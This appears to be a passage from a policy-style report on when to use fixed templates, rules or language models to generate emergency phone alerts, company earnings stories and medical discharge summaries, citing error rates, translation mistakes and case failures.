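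### Lessons from the wording

The bureau asked the public to comment on its drafts, and many of the changes made the English plainer. "Flying debris" became "flying objects", and "substantial shelter" became "sturdy shelter". "Do NOT go outside if the wind calms!" replaced a warning not to go out into the calm of the hurricane's eye, and readers can follow the new wording without knowing how a hurricane is structured.

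**An alert has to name the danger.** The bureau had proposed two general templates, for evacuation and sheltering in place, but dropped both. Commenters cited research showing that people are less likely to act if they don't know what the threat is, and warned that a vague order could cause panic. A canned fallback message should also name the threat, as in "Tornado danger in your area. Take shelter now", rather than just say "Take shelter now".

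**A template should have slots only for information the sender knows.** The draft template for a 911 outage, when people can't reach the emergency number, included a slot for the time service would return. The bureau removed it because officials often don't know that time. Otherwise, they would have had to guess or leave the slot blank. An industry group also noted that someone still has to decide how phones handle an empty or badly formatted slot.

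The bureau was less careful with another time slot, which it defined as the time when the emergency should end. The hazardous materials template uses that slot for the time when the materials "were released", so an official who followed the definition could announce at noon that a chemical had escaped at 6 p.m. The two times need separate slots with different names.

**A fixed value limits which storms a template can describe.** The severe thunderstorm template contains the words "DESTRUCTIVE 80 mile per hour winds", with no slot for the speed. It doesn't fit a storm with giant hail and weaker winds, and an official who used it for one would misstate the wind speed.

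Slot contents stay in the sender's language because phones will not translate them, which is why "central Walthall County" appears in the French sentence. The bureau feared that mixing in translated values would cause confusion, especially in languages that run from right to left or have a different grammar, and it accepted the carriers' view that live translation was not yet feasible. Leaving a place name untranslated does little harm, but the bureau also wants the location slot to accept free text so that officials can name towns, streets or landmarks. An entry such as "everyone south of the river except the hospital" would be useless to someone who reads only Korean, so officials should enter only names.

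**National wording can clash with local terms.** The City of Berkeley objected that the fire template tells people to leave at once, while in California an "evacuation warning" means they should get ready. The bureau replied that, under the state's definition, people who need extra time or have pets or livestock should leave during a warning. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the template tells everyone to leave.

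Local terms may not help either. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), written testimony to Congress, describes a study in which many people could not tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant preparing or leaving. "Evacuate your family and pets now" avoids that problem, but the set lacks a second fire template for people who should pack and wait. Berkeley also asked for two tsunami templates, one of them for boats and beaches only, and the bureau refused because the wording would have conflicted with the National Weather Service's alerts.

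**Officials don't have to use the templates**, although carriers have to support them. The bureau agreed with a commenter that templates should "aid the alert originator, but never replace her". When no template fits, an official can always write a message by hand. Handwritten messages are much worse for people who don't read English, though. GAO found that between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts only in English.

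### Mistakes in the translated templates

Professional translators wrote the 13 translations, and the bureau sought comments from native speakers, language teachers and community groups. Even so, the published French and German texts contain errors that change the meaning:

| Alert | English | Translation | What the translation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, storm surge | Issued "up to 36 hours" before dangerous conditions | French: "au moins 36 heures" | At least 36 hours before |
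| Tornado | People in a "mobile home" should move | German: "Wohnmobil" | A camper van |
| Tornado emergency | "TORNADO EMERGENCY" | French: "RISQUE DE TORNADE" | Risk of a tornado |
| Flash flood warning | "Dangerous" | French and German: "extremely dangerous" | The same wording as the flash flood emergency, the higher level |

The French hurricane text has the most serious error. A reader could conclude that the storm is at least a day and a half away when it is only hours away. The error is severe by the test used for the tornado warning, and it would recur in every French hurricane alert. The correct English text appears underneath, but people who depend on the French are the least able to check it against the English.

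The bureau received no comments on the Arabic, Italian and Portuguese drafts, and adopted them with minor changes because nobody had found a mistake. A lack of public comments is weak evidence that a translation is right. It would be better to pay a second translator to translate each template back into English without seeing the original, and then have a forecaster compare the result with the original.

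Still, these errors are easy to fix. The texts are public, anyone can ask the bureau to change them, and more than a year remains before any phone has to show them. One correction would apply to every later alert. If a model translated each alert as it went out, nobody could find its mistakes in advance.

### Why the FCC refused machine translation

In 2023 the FCC declined to require machine translation "at this time" and promised to keep studying it. When some commenters in the later proceeding asked the bureau to reconsider, it said it had no authority to do so.

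The arguments against machine translation come mainly from the commenters. Several said that accurate translation requires a person and that a wrong translation could seriously misinform people in an emergency. A group of state attorneys general and New York City warned of confusion and panic. None of these objections includes a measured error rate, and translation models have improved since.

The refusal still makes sense for the 18 alert types, whatever the current error rate. People can translate and check the 270 texts once, so a model would add almost nothing. The case for refusing is weaker for messages that fit no template.

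Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people receive a warning and 400 of them can't understand it in English. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1 in 100 translated warnings, it misleads an average of 4 people per warning. Even if misleading someone does ten times as much harm as leaving them uninformed, that is equivalent to leaving 40 people uninformed, while sending the warning only in English leaves 400 uninformed. With that weighting, the model would have to make a serious mistake in 1 in 10 translated warnings before English alone was as good. An approved template, if one exists, is better than either.

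### Machine translation at the National Weather Service

The National Weather Service uses machine translation for longer forecasts, watches and warnings on a separate website, but not for phone alerts. Its Spanish phone alerts use templates, partly because carriers support only a limited set of characters, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026).

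*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency and a translation company, LILT, built the system. They began in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where forecasters had translated hurricane bulletins by hand for decades. They trained a model on pairs of English and Spanish bulletins from 2017 to 2020. The model then drafted each new translation, a forecaster corrected it, and the system learned from the corrections.

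| Bulletin | Time by hand | Time in 2022 | Time in 2023 | Score in 2022 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| Public cyclone advisory | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes | 95% | 99% |

Much of the gain came from reusing translations. When a new sentence exactly matched one that a person had already reviewed, the system inserted the reviewed translation instead of generating a new one, so forecasters had to work only on the rest. The system was in effect building a collection of canned sentences, which saved a lot of time because weather bulletins are repetitive.

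The old human translations were an imperfect standard. LILT's linguists removed over 9,000 inconsistent or outdated items from about 44,000 sentences. They also found that San Juan's usual word for a thunderstorm, "tronada", was unfamiliar to Cubans and Mexicans, so the national model uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta".

The scores of 95 and 99 per cent measure how often the model predicted the word that a human editor wanted while the editor was working. For urgent warnings, the system can translate without an editor, and LILT does not calculate the score in that mode. The scores are therefore not direct evidence of how well the system translates these unedited warnings, where an error would do the most harm.

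For those texts, the agency relies on back-translation. A second model, not trained on weather, translates the text back into English, and software compares the result with the original. In the paper's example, "Tropical Weather Outlook", the Spanish translation was identical to the human translation, but the French one differed.

| Measure | Good result | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Above 50 | 6.6 | 0 |
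| Fuzzy matching | Above 70 | 42 | 69 |
| chrF++ | Above 50 | 29.6 | 38.7 |
| COMET | Above 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Edit rate | Below 30 | 200 | 33 |

The Spanish text scored worse on four of the five measures, although nothing was wrong with it. The second model had translated it as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", which uses different words from the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that such a short phrase is a poor test of the scores. They rely mainly on BLEU and COMET, because scores on the other measures are often lower when a text contains names and numbers.

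Names and numbers are the most important things to get right in a warning, and software can check them without any of these scores. It can confirm that every place, time and wind speed in the English text also appears in the Vietnamese one. Back-translation is more useful for the remaining words, where it can help find sentences that a bilingual forecaster should read.

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give no error rate for warnings translated without review, and they leave the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for later work. The website carries a disclaimer that a translation "may contain omissions and errors" and that the English text is authoritative, which is little help to someone who can't read English. GAO recommended that the agency set measurable performance goals, and the agency agreed.

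The service also depends on funding and a supplier contract. That contract lapsed in spring 2025, and translations stopped for several weeks, until late April. A template stored on a phone would have kept working. The new contract cut annual spending from about $1 million to $600,000 and left the agency with little ability to improve the models. At the end of 2025, 36 local offices and the National Hurricane Center offered AI translations, which take about a minute each, according to MeriTalk. But readers had to go through several menus on a separate website to find them.

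Even so, most of these bulletins would otherwise go untranslated. According to Smart Cities Dive, officials from two regional offices told GAO that AI was the only way to translate effectively in real time. That is a good reason to keep the service and measure its performance properly.

A platform's software can also introduce errors into a correct text. In 2024 the National Hurricane Center posted a Spanish message about Hurricane Beryl on Facebook, and Facebook's translator turned "marejada ciclónica", the correct term for storm surge, into "cyclonic dizziness" for English readers. The centre could have prevented this by including approved English text in the same post.

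### Alerts that people write by hand

Templates and models should be compared with the warnings people actually write, which are often incomplete. Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, lists five things that every warning should contain: the source, the hazard and its effects, the location, the time, and what to do. Only 8.5 per cent of the phone alerts that authorities sent between 2012 and 2022 contained all five.

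By comparison, 15 of the FCC's 18 templates include all five. The exceptions are the test message, the 911 outage alert (which has no time) and the earthquake alert (which has neither location nor time, because people have only seconds to drop and take cover).

Many officials still send 90-character messages, although the limit has been 360 for years. Sutton cites research finding that people are slower to act on such short messages because the messages leave too much out. Officials also use local codes, such as "Level 3" or "Set Status", without explaining them. US states have created more than 40 named alerts for missing people, and one state's "Gold Alert" may have a different name in a neighboring state.

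The training requirements do little to prevent this. Before a local authority can use the national alert system, one person must take a two-hour online course and one must show that they can send a message. The message sent in the monthly practice can be just "Test, Test, Test."

FEMA, the US disaster agency, paid for the Message Design Dashboard, a tool that supplies wording and leads officials through writing a message step by step. Sutton helped to design it, and it draws on research for the Warning Lexicon, a study by Sutton, Olson and Waugh that developed content for different kinds of warning. For example, an official might draft a wildfire alert that reads "LEVEL 3 for Zone 12," which such a tool would have to add to.

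| Element | In the draft | After prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | County Fire Department: |
| Hazard and effects | Missing | A wildfire may block roads and trap people |
| Location | A code | in Oak Valley, north of Mill Road, |
| Time | Missing | by 4 p.m. |
| Guidance | A code | Leave now and drive south. |

Sutton's team trained more than 500 emergency managers to use the dashboard. Their knowledge and skills improved significantly between tests taken before and after the course, but the tests did not measure whether the alerts they later sent were better. The training ended in May 2025, when the contract ended. Sutton wants all alert software to include similar prompts, even if officials remain free to ignore them.

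A language model could also expand "LEVEL 3 for Zone 12" into a complete message, but three of the five elements are missing from the draft, and the model may invent a cause, a deadline or a road. A template makes the official supply the missing elements. Poor writing by officials is therefore a reason to help them write, but it does not by itself show that a model would do better. A fair test would give officials and models the same incomplete notes, then count both invented facts and missing elements. Until an agency has run such a test, it can let a model shorten a message or replace jargon, with software locking the place, time and instruction beforehand.

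Sending too many alerts also does harm. A person who turns alerts off after an irrelevant message in the middle of the night will also miss the next tornado warning, perhaps in another state. In the comparison formula, an unnecessary alert counts as an error, and its severity includes the later warnings that people miss because of it.

### Failures in 2026

In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho. Its map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts at "Whata Bod". Mellen, in *'Whata Bod'*, reports that neither town exists. The office had used generative AI to draw the base map. It deleted the post two days after the forecast.

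A model doesn't need to generate town names. They are slot values that mapping software would have copied from a database, and a template with a fixed list of places would have rejected "Whata Bod". The mistake probably did little harm because the winds were mild and the names were absurd, but a plausible name in the wrong place would have been harder to notice. The agency doesn't commonly use AI for public material but doesn't forbid it, so local offices decide for themselves.

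In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-generated graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The manager wanted people in the county to pay attention to the risk, but the graphic was inaccurate (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*).

This failure is different from the invented towns. Predicting a band of high winds requires a weather model and a meteorologist, so better wording rules would not have made the graphic correct. The manager needed a rule that any forecast in a public message must come from a named forecast product. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but experts believe its use is already widespread. If an agency bans it without approving an alternative, staff may use it anyway, with nobody reviewing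 the results.

National Weather Service warnings arrived up to 20 minutes late as storms and tornadoes crossed Kentucky, Indiana and Ohio on the evening of 11 August 2026. An attempted upgrade to the agency's main alerting software had failed, according to WRKO's *Weather Warnings Delayed By Software Glitch Amid Deadly Midwest Storms* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. The problem lasted 74 minutes. Tornado warnings give an average of 13 minutes' notice, so many could have arrived after the storm. The storms killed at least three people, but it is not known whether the delay contributed.

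The warnings had been written but did not get through, so choosing between templates and models would not have prevented this failure. The Walthall County warning, with 17 minutes to run, would have reached phones three minutes after it expired. Other routes helped. Weather radio still worked, and the office in Jackson, Kentucky, posted on X by hand, naming four towns and telling people there to seek shelter. An agency can prepare such posts in advance as canned text, keep a backup route on separate software, and postpone upgrades when storms are on the way.

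### A method for each part

| Part | Method | Human role | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone warning | Template, with slots filled from the forecaster's record | Approves all wording in advance, and each warning before it goes out | Canned text that names the hazard |
| Local instructions that fit no template | A person writes, with prompts for the five elements | Supplies every fact | Phone warning without the extra detail |
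| Routine forecast | Rule-based generation | Checks samples and unusual weather | Previous forecast, clearly dated, or a table of values |
| Forecaster's discussion | A forecaster writes, and a model may suggest edits | Approves the final text | Publish late |
| Translated phone warning | Approved template in each language | A second translator checks each template | English template |
| Translation of longer texts | Approved sentences where they exist, and a model for the rest | Reviews hurricane bulletins before release and samples of urgent warnings | English text |

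The argument for templates is strongest for phone warnings. The hazards are few, the same advice applies each time, and readers can't check the message. The weak point is that templates don't cover every situation, so the agency should record every alert that officials write by hand and look for types that need a new template, starting with "get ready to leave".

Routine forecasts need more variety than a simple template allows, but their content is numerical, and rules have handled it for over thirty years. A language model might write livelier prose, but it would have to summarise long series of numbers, and GPT-4.1 often contradicted its data when doing this. Rules can also produce the forecast in several languages from the same data without translation, as FoG did.

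The forecast discussion is different because it relies partly on the forecaster's own judgment about which weather models to trust that day and how sure to be, which no data record contains. If a language model wrote the discussion from the data, the reasons it gave would be unsupported even when they sounded right. A language model can still point out an unclear sentence or a number that doesn't match the forecast.

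A hurricane advisory can wait five minutes for a bilingual forecaster, but a tornado warning can't, so they need different translation methods. For urgent text, software should copy the place, time and wind speed, use approved sentences for the threat and the advice, and let the model translate only the rest. If the numbers in the translation don't match those in the English text, the website should show only the approved sentences, followed by the English text.

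## Company earnings and other financial reports

Templates suit earnings reports because thousands of companies report the same few figures every quarter, and readers want to compare them with last year's results and analysts' forecasts. Reiter noted in 2018 that all the major text-generation companies worked in financial reporting, because the sector is large and different organisations need similar reports. Speed also matters, because large investors have the figures within seconds of their release, according to Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, and nobody can write a report that fast.

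### Figures that arrive with labels

US companies file their financial reports with machine-readable tags, in a format called XBRL. In the inline version, the tags are inside the document that people read. In simplified form, the tag for $1.64 billion of revenue would look like this:

| Number on the page | Meaning | Unit | Scale | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 | Revenue | US dollars | Millions | April to June |

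Software can copy a tagged number straight into a template slot, but the company chooses the tags and can get them wrong. If an employee sets the scale to thousands instead of millions, people still read $1.64 billion, while software reads $1.64 million. A tag can also have the wrong sign or period, or its definition may not quite match the number.

Some evidence suggests that such errors are rare in large companies' filings. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) used the tags of 45 large US companies as an answer key for testing language models. An AI assistant compared 400 tagged values with the filings and found them all correct, which suggests an error rate below about 0.75 per cent if the assistant missed nothing. The test ignored signs because companies display negative numbers inconsistently. Smaller companies may make more mistakes.

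Companies usually publish results first in a press release, without these tags. A system that needs to be fast can't always wait for the tagged filing, so someone has to turn the release into data.

### The Associated Press system

In mid-2014 the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, announced that software would write its earnings reports of 150 to 300 words, according to Nextgov's *The AP’s Newest Business Reporter Is an Algorithm* (2014). Analysts at Zacks Investment Research compile the figures from filings, press releases and share prices. Software from Automated Insights then assembles the text, using rules that AP's editors helped set (Roush, *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*, 2015).

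AP went from about 400 earnings stories a quarter to more than 3,000 within months, and to 4,000 by the end of 2015. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, White interviewed Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, who said that testing had exposed "a fair number of errors" but that mistakes had become rare and were far fewer than when people wrote the stories. Patterson gave no error rate, so a team can't use the claim in the comparison formula.

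The system was still running in July 2026, when the Associated Press (2026) published an automated story about Netflix, the video streaming company. The story reported that profit of 80 cents a share "topped" a forecast of 79 cents, while revenue of $12.56 billion "did not meet" a forecast of $12.57 billion. That shortfall is less than 0.1 per cent, and a reporter might have called the result "in line". The story also gives Netflix's own revenue forecast as "in the range of $12.86 billion", although a range needs two numbers. Each problem would take one new rule to fix.

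### The Netflix error of 2015

Eleven years earlier, the same system made a serious mistake about the same company. AP's automated story had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", although Netflix had beaten them, according to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*. Netflix had split its stock, giving shareholders six more shares for each one they held, and trading at the new price began on 15 July, the day it reported its results (Netflix, 2015).

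| | AP's automated story | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per share | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Forecast | 32 cents | About 4 cents |
| Share price since January | Down 71% | Roughly doubled |

AP had not confirmed the cause that day, but the arithmetic suggests it was the split, since the profit was for the new shares and the forecast was for the old ones. The split would also explain the false fall in the share price that Business Insider's *Humans* reports. If a price doubles and the company then divides each share into seven, the new price is 2/7 of the original, an apparent fall of 71 per cent.

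Patterson had said that almost the only remaining cause of errors was a number entered incorrectly. In this case, the numbers may all have been entered correctly, but the software compared figures that were not comparable. A check on the share count would have caught this. A profit of $26.3 million at 6 cents a share implies about 440 million shares, seven times as many as before the split. After a jump like that, the software should drop the sentences about the forecast and the share price and alert an editor, but it can still publish the profit and revenue.

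People also made mistakes that day. Liedtke's *Correction* changed the date of the split in a story an AP reporter had written by hand. Fortune (2015) gave Netflix's revenue as $1.481 billion, while AP gave $1.64 billion, probably because Fortune left out the DVD business. A template slot labelled "revenue" therefore needs a definition as well as a unit.

### Who acts on automated stories

Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu studied 2,268 mid-sized companies from 2012 to 2015, comparing their earnings announcements before and after AP's automated coverage began. The Foster School of Business reports that abnormal trading volume was 11 per cent higher on average for announcements with an automated story. Investors could also trade more shares at a given price. But the stories did not change how quickly prices adjusted, since large investors had already acted.

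The extra trading probably came from private investors. An error like the Netflix headline would mislead them, and they have fewer ways to check it. But many of the companies had received no news coverage before, and an investor who finds no story can still read the company's press release. Withholding a doubtful story therefore does little harm, so the system can do it whenever there is doubt. AP's editors sometimes stepped in themselves, assigning a reporter when something unusual happened, such as a major bankruptcy.

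### Bloomberg's summaries

In January 2025 Bloomberg, a financial news company, began putting AI-generated summaries at the top of its articles. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported when President Trump would announce car tariffs, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed the summary.

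Bloomberg said that 99 per cent of its AI-generated news summaries met its standards, according to Best of AI's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025). A failure rate of 1 per cent would be 50 times that of the template in the worked example of the comparison formula, although some failures may not be factual errors. The task was also easier than writing from a filing, because journalists had already selected and checked the facts.

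Bloomberg also said its journalists had "full control" of the summaries, but *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they could not stop the system from publishing errors. If the staff are right, readers saw the mistakes before anyone could block them.

### Wrong figures in longer reports

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested free generation from filings. Four models wrote 1,440 memos of about 1,000 words each, covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the company's documents. The fourth column below shows the calculated number of memos that would contain an error if errors were independent.

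| Model | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with an error, if independent | Memos with an error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63 | 1.8% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 1.3% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 1.2% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53 | 1.2% | 47% | 41% |

About four in ten memos contained a contradiction, even though 98 per cent of claims were correct. GPT-5.5's errors were the most concentrated. It had slightly more memos without contradictions than the other models, but 25 of its 360 memos contained six or more. In 132 cases it wrongly wrote that the company had not disclosed a figure. One memo on Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores, made this error about comparable sales growth, which the earnings release gave as 0.8 per cent.

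People confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions that the software had flagged, but the software also missed errors. In its section on the latest quarter, the same Home Depot memo gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These are evidently annual figures, because the company's total sales that quarter were $39.7 billion. The software marked all three claims as partially verified. A rule that no part may exceed the total would have caught them.

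Luo and colleagues planned to measure how often the software wrongly marked a claim as verified, but their paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be.

Other tests show what kinds of mistake to look for:

- **Scale.** Nandula had ten small models quote the line from a filing that contained each answer. Of the wrong answers that still passed every automatic check, 57 per cent had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions.
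- **Period.** Another 30 per cent came from the wrong period or column of the right line. Asked for Bank of America's change in derivatives over nine months, one model gave −2,874 instead of 3,145. Letting a model retry after a failed check never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed.
- **Calculation.** Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, had models calculate tables of financial measures from Chinese companies' statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71 per cent of the tables entirely right when the prompt included the formulas, and 38 per cent when it did not.
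- **Comparison.** In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Fin-RATE* (2026), the accuracy of 17 models fell by about 19 per cent when questions moved from a single document to one company's filings over several years. Comparing companies lowered it by about 14 per cent.

Models also make mistakes with signs and denominators. Luo and colleagues found growth figures with the wrong sign. Wrong growth calculations made up 6 to 25 per cent of the contradictions they found, depending on the model.

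Models have improved at reading single figures. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid numbers in annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 95.6 per cent right. But newer models still struggle with longer financial work. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2 out of 100 on *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of research tasks. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which covers professional spreadsheets in finance and other fields, Gemini 4 Argon came first but passed only 38.3 per cent of attempts. That was 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so progress is fast. These two tests measure performance on whole tasks, not how often a finished report contains a wrong figure.

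### One quarter, two methods

The Netflix results that AP's software mishandled in 2015 fit in a simple record. The figures come from Associated Press' *Netflix delivers strong 2Q with 3.3 million more customers* (2015), except for the previous year's revenue and the share counts, which are derived from those figures.

| | Second quarter 2015 | Second quarter 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.64 billion | $1.33 billion |
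| Profit | $26.3 million | $71 million |
| Shares, adjusted for the split | About 440 million | About 440 million |

A template could produce this:

> Netflix earned $26.3 million in the second quarter, or 6 cents a share, down 63 per cent from $71 million a year earlier. Revenue rose 23 per cent to $1.64 billion.

The software divides profit by the number of shares to get earnings of 6 cents per share. To get the percentage change in profit, it divides the fall of $44.7 million by last year's profit of $71 million. Dividing by this year's profit instead would give an impossible fall of 170 per cent. If last year's result was a loss, a percentage change makes no sense, so a separate rule should print the two amounts.

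A reader will want to know why profit fell while revenue rose, and the record does not contain the reason. Suppose the filing includes this invented sentence: "Net income decreased mainly because of higher content and marketing costs in new markets." A model could draft:

> Netflix attributed the fall to higher spending on content and marketing in new markets.

Attributing the reason to the company is important because an editor can confirm from the filing that the company gave it, but not that it is true or complete. If the model wrote "Profit fell because Netflix is struggling abroad", it would be adding an opinion that the filing does not support.

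The model needs to be given the right passage. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that 20 models averaged 77.9 per cent accuracy, but only 12.0 per cent when the search software had failed to find enough of the relevant text. It is safer to give the model the whole section in which management discusses the results. The model should write no numbers, and it should return the sentence it relied on so that the editor can compare that sentence with the model's explanation. If the model finds no explanation, the story can go out without one, but the story should not claim that the company gave none, which is risky given GPT-5.5's 132 false statements about missing figures.

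### Rules on misleading statements

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of important facts, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with trading in securities. A company that announced a 23 per cent rise in revenue but left out a 63 per cent fall in profit could violate the rule even though the revenue figure was true. Investors who sue under the rule generally have to show intent or recklessness. A company that knows how often model-written text contains errors, but publishes such text without checking it, may find it harder to argue that it was not reckless.

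Another US law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, if the forecasts are identified as such and come with meaningful warnings about what could change the result. A template can supply the label, but the warnings have to reflect the company's actual risks, so someone should review them each quarter instead of reprinting them.

US brokers also have duties under the rules of FINRA, which oversees them. In 2024 FINRA reminded brokers that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Those rules require communications with customers to be fair and balanced, and a supervisor has to approve many of them before use. Singapore's financial regulator has called for risk controls designed for AI, as Zhang, Fu and colleagues note. Approved wording makes such duties easier to meet.

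### A method for each part

| Part | Method | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | Template, filled from tagged data or a feed that people compile | Profit, share count and profit per share agree, and no part exceeds the total | Hold the story and call an editor |
| Comparison | Rules calculate the change and choose the wording | Both figures have the same definition, period, unit and share basis | Leave out the comparison |
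| Explanation | A model drafts a sentence from the filing, without numbers | An editor compares it with the company's own sentence | Publish without an explanation |
| Outlook | Template, filled with the company's own forecast and its warnings | The period is right, and the wording fits a range or a single figure | Quote the press release |

The headline figures can go out at once, and the explanation can follow once an editor approves it. A longer research memo needs the same division, with software filling in every figure from the data. The analyst's opinion can't be taken from the filing, so the analyst should write it, or at least decide what it is before a model puts it into words.

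## Medical summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next. A template alone can't write one, because most of the information it needs has no field in the hospital's records. A potassium result has its own field, but the reason a doctor stopped a drug is usually in a written note, if anyone recorded it. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, which describes a GPT-4 system that drafts these summaries at five London hospitals, reports that about 80 per cent of the electronic health record is free text.

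Some of the content of a discharge summary is not in the inpatient notes. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* found that this content came mainly from older clinical records and referral letters, and some of it from the doctor's memory and reasoning. No method can recover a fact that nobody wrote down, so a doctor has to add it.

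When the source is speech, the record may also be wrong before any software summarises it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tests two AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In simulated consultations, interpreters made 20 errors, of which one scribe carried 11 into the note and the other carried 12. Of the 10 errors that changed or left out something the patient said, the first scribe carried over 8 and the second carried over all 10.

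### BabyTalk and the monitor readings

Neonatal intensive care is unusual in having plenty of structured data. BT-45, the first BabyTalk system, summarised about 45 minutes of readings taken every second, along with events such as drug doses. Its rules found patterns in the readings, grouped related events, chose the medically important ones and put them into sentences. For example, they combined three attempts to insert a line into a vein into one failed procedure.

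In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues tested whether the texts led to good decisions. They showed 35 doctors and nurses 24 scenarios each: eight as graphs, eight as texts written by people and eight as texts generated by BT-45. The staff had three minutes to choose from 18 possible actions. Their score was the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones.

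The average was 0.39 with the human texts, 0.34 with BT-45 and 0.33 with graphs. The last two did not differ significantly. The human texts were never a practical alternative, since some of those in an earlier, similar experiment had taken several hours to write. BT-45's results also varied a great deal with the action the baby needed:

| Main action needed | Score with human text | Score with BT-45 text |
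|---|---|---|
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The result in the last row occurred because BT-45's rules gave little importance to false readings from faulty or loose sensors. That is sensible when the baby needs treatment, but when the sensor is the problem, the text leaves out the information staff have to act on. To handle both cases, the software would first have to determine which kind of problem it was describing.

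The temperature scenarios went badly for a different reason. BT-45 reported the baby's core and skin temperatures separately, while a person compared them, writing "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down" (T2 is the skin temperature). The two texts otherwise contained much the same information.

A later system, BT-Nurse, summarised a nurse's 12-hour shift. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe a two-month trial on a working ward in Edinburgh, where 54 nurses gave 165 ratings of summaries about babies in their care. The nurses found the summary understandable in 90 per cent of cases, accurate in 70 per cent and helpful in 59 per cent. Most of the other ratings were neutral, and the nurses called a summary inaccurate in 5.5 per cent of cases.

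Most of the nurses' comments on content were requests for missing information. Many of these requests arose because BT-Nurse covered only two of the body's ten systems, but even excluding those, nurses asked for more content far more often than for less. One nurse wanted the summary for a very small baby to include the size of the breathing tube, which BT-Nurse always left out because it usually doesn't matter.

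Another 46 comments concerned incorrect content, and most of those errors came from bugs. For example, the program sometimes listed problems that staff had already resolved, because it misread a table in the database. A bug like that is much easier to fix than writing a rule for each detail that matters only occasionally. A language model might help with those details.

### Templates and GPT-4 on the same data

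Portet, who had worked on BT-45, later helped compare a template system directly with GPT-4 (Zhou, Ringeval and Portet, 2026). The reports were for speech therapists whose patients do cognitive remediation, exercises for memory, attention and similar skills, remotely by computer. Both systems used the same variables, which experts had checked. Eight speech therapists and final-year students judged the reports on nine criteria. The templates did better on reliability and traceability and GPT-4 did better on concision, which PulseAugur's *LLMs and templates offer trade-offs for AI clinical report generation* describes as a trade-off.

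GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably seem more reliable, but its output would be no easier to trace, because templates are traceable by design. The comparison also started with clean variables. For most medical summaries, a person or another system first has to extract the facts from notes or speech, which a template can't do.

### Error rates in notes and discharge summaries

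Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. They vary partly because some are measured per sentence and others per document, and per-sentence rates are much lower. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of model-written notes from 18 experimental set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47 per cent of the sentences were hallucinated, and that 44 per cent of those could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45 per cent.

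About 0.65 per cent of sentences therefore contained a significant hallucination. If errors were independent, a 25-sentence note would have a 31 per cent chance of containing a hallucination and a 15 per cent chance of containing a significant one. The real figures are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents, as they did in GPT-5.5's investment memos. Asgari and colleagues all worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes note-taking software, so an independent replication would be useful.

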